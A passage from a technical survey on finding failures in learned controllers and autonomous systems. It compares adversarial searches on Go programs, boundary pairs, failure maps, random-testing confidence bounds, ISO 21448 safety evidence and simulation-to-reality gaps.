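These searches return a failure without a similar scenario that the agent passes. But a search for single failures can produce a boundary pair if it starts from a success and tries only small changes. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) did this with programs for Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. The strongest programs combine a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a tree search that looks ahead.

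Lan and colleagues took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones that make no real difference, mostly in territory that already belongs to one player. In one original position, KataGo, the strongest of the four programs they tested, chooses a move that kills a large group of white stones. With two irrelevant stones added, it saves four of its own stones instead and gives up much more territory, a mistake that even amateurs can see.

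People can't judge every position from games at this level, so a version of KataGo that runs 800 simulations (steps of looking ahead) per move estimates the chance of winning. An added stone counts as irrelevant if it changes this estimate by at most 10 percentage points compared with passing. The tested program fails if it played well in the original position but its move in the new one lowers the estimate by at least 50 points, provided the original move is still good in the new position.

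Each game offers about 600,000 altered positions, too many to evaluate with the slow examiner, so Lan and colleagues first rule out most of them with a faster check. Suppose they want positions where the tested program misjudges the chance of winning by at least 0.5. The added stones can change the examiner's estimate by at most 0.1, so the program's estimate for the new position must differ from the examiner's estimate for the original by at least 0.4. Checking this with the tested program is quick and rules out more than 99% of the candidates. The search is usually over 100 times faster than evaluating every position with the examiner.

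The table shows how often the search found a losing move by KataGo in 19 games that AlphaGo Zero, another program, had played against itself.

| Simulations per move | One added stone | Two added stones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 84% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% |

Three amateur players checked 100 examples from all the experiments and quickly agreed that the added stones were irrelevant in 90% of them. They recognized every losing move by a network alone as a mistake, but only 70% of those by programs that looked ahead. The examiner's judgment therefore matters more for the stronger programs.

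The two positions in each pair are nearly as close as Go allows, and Lan and colleagues found them without mapping the boundary between passing and failing. The pairs also helped explain the failures by showing that the network relies too heavily on the most recent move. Averaging the network's suggestions over two different orders of the same moves reduced the attack's success rate from 84% to 58% with one added stone, and from 100% to 89% with two.

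However, the positions, though legal, may never occur in a real game, and Lan and colleagues had no way to steer a program into them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) solved this problem by training an opponent that wins complete games. The opponent leads KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the group. The attack works even when KataGo runs up to 10 million simulations per move, and one of the researchers learned to win in the same way without a computer's help.

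### Refutation and repair

Searching for failures is most useful when someone claims that an agent is safe. One valid failure disproves the claim that an agent never fails, and anyone with the same agent and simulator can check that failure. The Go opponent showed that a program far stronger than any human can still be easy to beat with a simple strategy. Finding this weakness required no map, and a map of ordinary positions might have missed it.

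A single failure can't refute a claim about frequency. If a developer claims that the humanoid falls less than once in 100,000 episodes, one fall from a chosen starting state doesn't contradict that claim. The failure also has to be repeatable, so Indago's tests use ten runs when the simulator's results vary.

Supporters also argue that a failure gives developers something to repair. Kim, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SafePlanner*, ran 20,635 tests of Apollo's planning software and found 520 hazardous behaviors, which they traced to 15 causes. They corrected four of the causes, and the problems disappeared without apparent side effects. But Apollo's planner is hand-written, so an engineer can find the faulty rule and change it for every situation where it applies.

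Developers usually have to retrain a learned agent to fix a failure. Biagiola and Tonella continued training their agents on the environments where they had found failures, and the agents learned to handle all of them. This shows that the failures were avoidable, but not that the agents could then handle similar environments.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested versions of KataGo that had trained on positions from the ring attack. The original opponent no longer won any games against one such version. After further training against it, the opponent won up to 92% of games with a slight variation of its old strategy. This further training used 8% as much computation as the defense.

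Tseng and colleagues then alternated between training the attacker and the defender for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers but lost 42% of its games to the final attacker, even with 65,536 simulations per move. Another attacker, trained separately with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% of its games when the defender ran 512 simulations. All these attackers used some form of the ring attack. People find the variations about equally easy to defend against, but the network evidently had to learn each one separately.

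### What surrounds the failure

To tell whether a repair is complete, a developer needs to know how far the failure extends. The Go pairs don't show this, although the search effort gives a rough indication. With two stones, Lan and colleagues could make the networks of KataGo and a weaker program, CGI, misjudge the winner in every game. But the search evaluated about 6,150 positions per game for KataGo and only 40 for CGI, so such failures are probably much more common around CGI's positions. Readers can't see this difference if a report gives only the pairs or only the 100% success rate.

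A focused search can also miss many nearby failures. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri, Lambertenghi et al., 2025) presents Foresee, which looks for near misses in drives that ended without a collision. It cuts out a few seconds around each near miss, replaces the other vehicle or changes its steering, and reruns the scene. Across two learned driving systems, InterFuser and Transfuser, it caused about 122 collisions, compared with 53 when the scenes came from random points in the drives.

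For InterFuser, the researchers also searched every second of every drive, which took about 43 days of computation and found 233 collisions. Foresee found 94 in scenes of the same length. Some of the 233 are probably the same collision found from overlapping scenes, so Foresee may have missed fewer than the difference between these counts. Even so, a tester who saw only Foresee's results would not know how many other moments in the same drives could end in a crash.

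In Uesato and colleagues' experiments, estimating how often an agent fails took many more episodes than finding a single failure. In the driving task, their predictor needed about 5 episodes to find one failure but 750 to estimate the failure probability to within a factor of three, because the estimate has to account for every kind of failure. For the humanoid, it needed 33 and 15,000 episodes, respectively.

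A search that finds nothing is even harder to interpret. Uesato and colleagues also replayed the starting conditions that had made an agent fail during training. One humanoid agent passed all of them but still fell under others. A tester who ran only this replay would have wrongly concluded that training had removed the failures.

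## A map of the failure region and a list of failures compared as evidence

Some of the methods described so far return points on a boundary or a map of a whole region, while others return a list of failures. The table compares what they vary, what they assume and what resources they need.

| Method | What varies | Verdict | Assumption about the boundary | Cost | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
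| DeepJanus | Shape of a road | Car stays in its lane | Small changes to a road lead toward it | About 85 drives per pair (good car) | Boundary pairs |
| Backtracking search | Actions in a game | No unsafe state | None, but it follows one route | Many repetitions of each action | Boundary states of the task |
| GenBo | Car's position, speed and heading | Car stays in its lane for 12.5 s | Each change makes driving harder | Up to 400 evaluations for 1 to 11 pairs | Boundary pairs |
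| AlphaTest | Physics of the task | Controller adapts after more training | Each parameter makes the task harder in one direction | Up to three training sessions per point | Maps of adaptation and forgetting |
| Bayesian safety validation | Approach angle and distance | Network finds the runway | Nearby scenarios behave alike | 999 runs for the map | Map and failure probability |
| Computed limits | Distances of other cars | No collision or rule violation | A pass covers all easier cases | 1 to 5 runs per test | Failure rates at the limit and on easier cases |
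| Failure-boundary profiles | One factor, such as corridor width | Attempt; clean pass | Success only rises or only falls | 36 runs per corridor | Two curves |
| Failure-boundary learning | State within a robot's run | Policy can still succeed | The failing phase contains the crossing | 16 to 32 continuations per state, or one phase label | Phase in which the run failed |
| Indago (hill climbing) | Settings of the environment | Agent fails | None | 100 environments for 3 to 13 failures | List of failures |

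The costs are in different units, from a single processed image to a whole training session.

### What each result allows a tester to conclude

In the earlier example of the braking car with the road marking, the car at 7 m/s fails at every gap below 7.3 m and also between 8.6 m and 8.9 m, but the tester doesn't know about the second range.

A single failure at a gap of 8.7 m refutes the claim that the car stops whenever the gap is at least 7.3 m. This conclusion requires only that the test is valid and the verdict is repeatable. But we can't infer from this failure whether the car stops at 8.5 m.

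Suppose a search returns 50 failures, 49 of them between 6.3 m and 7.3 m and one at 8.7 m. The list shows that the car can fail at different distances. It doesn't show that there are two separate failure regions, because it contains no passes, and the car might fail everywhere from 6.3 m to 8.7 m. The number 49 mostly reflects where the search spent its runs. In *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023) point out that in systems with numerical inputs, a slight change to a failing input often produces another failure with the same cause, and even a large distance between two failing inputs doesn't prove that their causes differ.

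A boundary pair at 7.28 m and 7.31 m locates one crossing of the boundary, on one line through the scenario space. The pair alone isn't a sign of a defect, because every controller with a limit has such pairs. Li and colleagues distinguish tests of robustness, which check that small changes have small effects, from tests of safety, which need extreme values. A boundary pair can serve as a test of robustness only if the tester also reports the margins. Here the margins are −2 cm and +1 cm, so the change had a small effect.

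A map covers scenarios that nobody has run, so it needs an assumption about how the controller behaves between the runs. Suppose the car passes at 10 m with a margin of 2.7 m, and the tester assumes the margin changes by at most 1 m for every metre of gap. Under that assumption, this one run proves that the car passes at every gap from 7.3 m to 12.7 m. The conclusion is false because the assumption doesn't hold at the road marking, and nothing about the run at 10 m would reveal the mistake.

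The mapping methods in the table rely on assumptions of this kind. In Bayesian safety validation, the assumption is in the kernel, the formula for how covariance falls with distance. Moss and colleagues chose a kernel that lets neighboring scenarios differ considerably and set its length scale to about 0.9, so two scenarios one unit apart have a correlation of about 33%. The kernel treats all directions alike, so the map also depends on how a tester scales the approach angle relative to the distance.

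Random testing requires no assumption about the boundary's shape. If a controller's true failure rate is *e*, the chance that *N* independent runs all pass is (1 − *e*)ᴺ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

failure rate ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*) ≈ 3/*N*

With no failures in 3,000 runs, the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Dietrich and colleagues give the general rule, called binomial tail inversion, which also works when some runs fail. One failure in 3,000 runs raises the limit to 0.16%, and three raise it to 0.26%. The runs have to be independent draws from the conditions in which the controller will operate.

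This result gives a failure frequency but does not identify the gaps at which the car fails. If gaps in real use are spread evenly between 8 m and 308 m, the road marking affects exactly 0.1% of them. The car then has a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 random tests, even though it crashes every time the gap is 8.7 m.

### How many pairs a complete boundary needs

A boundary has one dimension fewer than the scenario space. To cover it at a resolution of 5% per parameter, a tester can divide the range of all parameters but one into 20 steps and look for a boundary pair along the remaining parameter for each combination:

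number of pairs ≈ 20^(number of parameters − 1)

Five bisection runs locate the boundary to within about 3% of the last parameter's range, if the verdicts at both ends are already known. The table assumes five runs per pair and one minute per run.

| Parameters | Boundary pairs | Runs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 100 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 3 | 400 | 2,000 | 33 hours |
| 4 | 8,000 | 40,000 | 28 days |
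| 6 | 3.2 million | 16 million | 30 years |

These figures assume that the verdict changes once on each line and doesn't vary between runs. Repeating every run ten times would increase the time for three parameters from 33 hours to about two weeks.

Running simulations in parallel on a thousand computers could finish the six-parameter boundary in 11 days, but two more parameters would raise the time to 12 years. A surrogate model reduces the number of runs by relying on assumptions, and the saving is only as reliable as those assumptions.

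DeepJanus searches a much larger space. Each road has 18 parameters, two coordinates for each of nine movable control points. Covering the whole boundary at 5% resolution would take about 10²² pairs, and one search for the good car returned about 14, so a DeepJanus archive can only sample the boundary, not map it.

The number of random runs needed, by contrast, doesn't depend on the number of parameters. Establishing the 0.1% limit takes 3,000 runs whether a scenario has two parameters or two hundred.

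### Islands of failure

A tester can save runs by following a boundary after finding one point on it. From a known boundary pair, the tester moves a short way along the expected boundary, tests one scenario on each side of it and bisects between them. The two scenarios start close together, so finding the next pair takes only a few runs.

This works as long as the boundary is connected. Suppose both the gap and the speed vary, and the car fails at the road marking only at speeds from 6.8 m/s to 7.2 m/s. In the plane of gap and speed, these failures form a small island inside the passing region, with its own closed boundary. At 7 m/s, a search that never tests more than 40 cm from the main boundary reaches a gap of about 7.7 m at most, but the island starts at 8.6 m. The search can therefore trace all of the main boundary without finding the island.

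Random runs rarely land on the island. If the gap and the speed each have a range of eight units, the island covers about 0.19% of the plane, and it takes about 1,600 runs to have a 95% chance of hitting it. With six parameters and an island that spans 5% of each parameter's range, the same chance would take about 190 million runs. Such an island adds little to the overall failure rate unless its conditions are common in real use.

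*Discovering Boundary Values of Feature-based Machine Learning Classifiers through Exploratory Datamorphic Testing* (2021) describes the same problem in classifiers. One of its search strategies draws two starting points and looks for a border between them, which works only if the classifier puts them in different classes. A starting point is less likely to fall inside a smaller region. A random walk was the best strategy on average for finding borders, because it can begin with points that are all in one class and needs only a border close enough to reach. But no strategy found a border for some poorly trained models, which classified every mushroom in the data as poisonous.

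Searches for controller boundaries therefore need a way to leave the boundary they have found. When Riccio and Tonella left the novelty reward out of DeepJanus in preliminary experiments, the search tended to get stuck on a tiny part of the frontier. Exploration rules and random runs, as in Bayesian safety validation, make a search more likely to find an island, but they can't show that it has found every island.

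Isolated failures do occur in practice, as with the autopilots that passed hard cases but failed easier ones. A search for single failures may have an advantage in finding them if it starts from many scattered scenarios, because one hit is enough. The tester can then trace the boundary of the isolated failure region from that hit.

### Do boundary tests predict new failures better?

A direct comparison would give two searches the same number of runs, one to locate the boundary and the other to collect failures. It would then measure how well each set of results predicts whether new scenarios pass or fail. No published experiment of this kind has turned up for learned controllers or other software.

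The closest study, by Jodat and colleagues, compares tests near the boundary with random tests. Of the 16 requirements they used, 15 were for simulated control systems from the aerospace company Lockheed Martin, and one was for software that divides a network's bandwidth between applications. None of these systems is a learned controller.

Every method had the same time budget and spent half of it on a shared starting procedure, mostly random tests. The methods then chose further tests in different ways:

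- **Regression tree:** This method splits the earlier tests by parameter values and finds the two groups with average margins closest to zero, one positive and one negative. It draws new tests within 5% of the values that separate these groups. If one of those values is 20, the next test uses a number between 19 and 21.
- **Logistic regression:** This method fits a straight boundary to the verdicts, draws a few random tests and runs the one closest to that boundary.
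- **Surrogate models:** This method draws tests from the whole space and predicts their margins. A predicted margin of 8 with a typical error of 2 counts as a pass without a run. A prediction of −1 could be anything from −3 to 1, so the method runs that test.
- **Random search:** This method keeps drawing tests from the whole space.

A learning program turned each set of results into rules of the form "if these conditions hold, the system fails". Jodat and colleagues then checked the rules on new random tests. In the table, recall is the share of actual failures that the rules predicted, and precision is the share of predicted failures that were real.

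| Choice of tests | Requirements with significantly better accuracy than random search | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate models | 14 of 16 | 88% | 72% |
| Near the boundary, regression tree | 9 of 16 | 85% | 64% |
| Near the boundary, logistic regression | 7 of 16 | 87% | 62% |
| Random search | – | 83% | 57% |

Tests near the boundary led to more accurate rules than random tests for about half of the requirements, but the overall improvement was small. Their advantage grew with time because random search stopped improving while the other methods kept improving.

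The surrogate method did best, with an average accuracy of 83%. It still relies largely on boundary testing, because after the starting procedure it runs the system only where the predicted verdict is uncertain, mostly near the predicted boundary. It fills the rest of the space with predicted verdicts. The result suggests that a good map needs precise information at the boundary and at least rough information everywhere else.

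Jodat and colleagues warn against judging such methods by the number of failures they find. By that measure, their own method would have won by a margin they consider unrealistically wide. Its rules were only 2% to 14% more accurate than those of the alternatives.

The rules were also useful in a way that a list of failures isn't. One rule for an aircraft autopilot predicts that the plane will not reach its target altitude if its nose points steeply down and the throttle is almost closed for the first 300 seconds. An engineer can check this rule against the aircraft's handbook and conclude that the failures are invalid. Jodat and colleagues checked 56 autopilot rules this way and confirmed that 47 described invalid tests. For the network software, an expert approved all seven rules, including one limiting the combined traffic in three classes that he said he couldn't have worked out from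 his own tests and experience.

There is also some evidence that failures from a list carry over to new scenarios. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) collects failures with adaptive stress testing and another search method, then uses principal component analysis to find the main patterns in which the failures vary. These patterns, called eigenfailures, caused collisions again when applied to the same and similar driving scenarios. This shows that a list can reveal a repeatable weakness, but not how far the scenario has to change before the weakness disappears. The study also reports that mode collapse, in which a search keeps returning the same kind of failure, remains a problem.

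The experiments on retraining controllers for cars and robot arms don't settle the question either, because they measure how well a controller performs after training, not how well a tester can predict its failures beforehand.

A fair comparison would also have to include the passes found during the search for failures. The 87 parking environments in which Indago's hill climbing found no failure contain information about where the agent succeeds, and a report that lists only the failures omits it.

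### Objections to maps and lists

Critics can object that most of a map is prediction. Li and colleagues make a related distinction between a violation a tester has observed and a risk inferred from a substitute measure. The inference may be wrong exactly where a user relies on it.

A defender of maps can reply that every conclusion about an untested scenario needs an assumption, including the conclusion that a repaired failure is also gone from nearby scenarios. A tester can also check a map without trusting the surrogate behind it, by drawing new random scenarios from the part marked as passing, in proportion to how often they occur in use. If 3,000 are drawn and all pass, the failure rate in that part is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of parameters or how badly the surrogate fits. The tester then has a limit on how often failures occur in a known part of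 the map, though that part could still contain a small island of failures.

The main objection to lists is that they don't show how far a failure extends, and so can't show where the controller is safe. Supporters of lists can answer that a developer doesn't need the complete boundary to repair a failure. With six parameters, bisecting outward from one failure in both directions along each parameter takes 12 bisections, or about 60 runs, while mapping the complete boundary would take 16 million. The 12 boundary pairs give the width of the failure region along six lines through one point, but not its full shape. After retraining, the developer can rerun the pairs to check whether the region has shrunk or only moved away from the original failure.

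With few parameters, a tester can get both a map of the failure region and a list of failures. Moss and colleagues point out that a search that estimates the failure probability also finds individual failures and can identify the most likely one.

### What ISO 21448 asks for

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even though no component is faulty. ISO (2022) gives the example of an emergency braking system that brakes because it mistakes a road sign for a vehicle. Every part works as designed, but the perception isn't good enough. The standard calls the circumstance that leads to the mistake a triggering condition. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in electrical and electronic components.

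Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) explain in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* that the standard divides scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are known or unknown and hazardous or not. Developers have to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios, but the two need different evidence.

A list of failures is a natural start for unknown hazards, since each new failure turns an unknown hazard into a known one. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes this process for a navigation system in simulation. When the system violates a safety limit in a generated scenario, the tool flags an unknown hazard. Engineers record the scenario as a known hazard, develop a remedy and then try to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. A single scenario isn't enough to show this, because the braking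 car may pass at 8.7 m after retraining and still fail at 8.65 m.

Boundary pairs and maps are more useful once a hazard is known, because they show the conditions under which it occurs. *When and How Severely* (2026) applies them to driving models that combine vision, language and action. It measures how much sensor noise the model tolerates in each of six situations before the error in its planned path exceeds a limit. These noise thresholds, with 95% confidence intervals, serve as evidence in a safety argument based on ISO 21448. A single threshold for all six situations would have been unnecessarily strict in four of them. The study adds a separate limit on the share of severe errors, since two kinds of noise can cause the same average error but different risks.

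Neither kind of evidence shows that the remaining unknown hazards are rare enough. For this, developers need an acceptance criterion, which states how much risk is tolerable, and a validation target, a test result that would show that the criterion is met. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, work through the standard's example of an emergency brake that must not brake without reason. The criterion is that such events happen no more often than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers:

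distance between collisions = total distance driven per year / rear-end collisions per year

Suppose drivers in a country cover 600 billion km a year and cause 300,000 rear-end collisions, or one every 2 million km. If unintended braking happens independently and at a constant rate, test cars have to drive about 6 million km, three times that distance, without an event to show with 95% confidence that it happens less than once every 2 million km. A safety factor of two would double the test distance to 12 million km. Betschinske and colleagues note that the same calculation for more highly automated cars gives distances too long to drive in practice.

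They also distinguish microscopic risk, the risk in a single scenario, from macroscopic risk, the average risk to society. A map describes microscopic risk in many scenarios. Turning it into macroscopic risk requires an operating model, and the result still leaves out any hazard that depends on a parameter nobody included. Random tests in simulation also miss such hazards. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed methods for reducing the amount of road testing and found none that could fully replace it.

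### The gap between simulation and reality

Suppose the braking car needs 7.3 m to stop in simulation but 8 m on a real road. A failure found at 6.5 m in simulation is still a failure on the road. The boundary pair at 7.28 m and 7.31 m no longer straddles the boundary because both tests fail, which can happen when testers repeat very close pairs outside the simulator. The map wrongly shows a pass between 7.3 m and 8 m, but its pass at 12 m is still correct.

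A tester with a map can allow for such an error. If they expect the boundary to shift by at most 1 m, they can treat everything from 6.3 m to 8.3 m as uncertain and rely on the rest. A list without margins doesn't show which failures are close to the boundary and might disappear on the road. The most likely failures are especially sensitive to such a shift, because they tend to be just beyond the boundary. But a tester can check a listed failure with a few runs on a test track, which isn't possible for a whole map.

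Treating the gap as a shift works only if the simulator includes the cause of the failure. If it leaves out low sun, for example, the real failures may be far inside the region the map shows as safe.

Even two simulators can disagree about whether a test passes. *SimFusion* (2026) combines a fast, simple simulator with a slow, detailed one. It reran a sample of tests that had passed in the simple simulator in the detailed one, where 20% failed for an emergency braking system and 16% for the motion planner FrenetiX. A map from the simple simulator alone would have shown these failures as passes. The tests came from a search for failures, so the disagreement would probably be smaller in ordinary traffic. *SimFusion* predicts where the two simulators will disagree and uses the detailed one there. Across three case studies, it found on average 2.1 times as many failures as a search that used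 only the detailed simulator.

*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) applies a similar idea to a target system and a proxy that is easier to test. In a robot manipulation task, it made 70 evaluations, the first ten at random, and found a failure that occurred on the target system but not in the simulation. In another task, a four-legged robot had to follow a commanded speed. It failed at high speeds because it came too close to the boxes around the test area and its obstacle avoidance stopped it. Those failures come from the layout of the test area and would probably disappear in a larger area.
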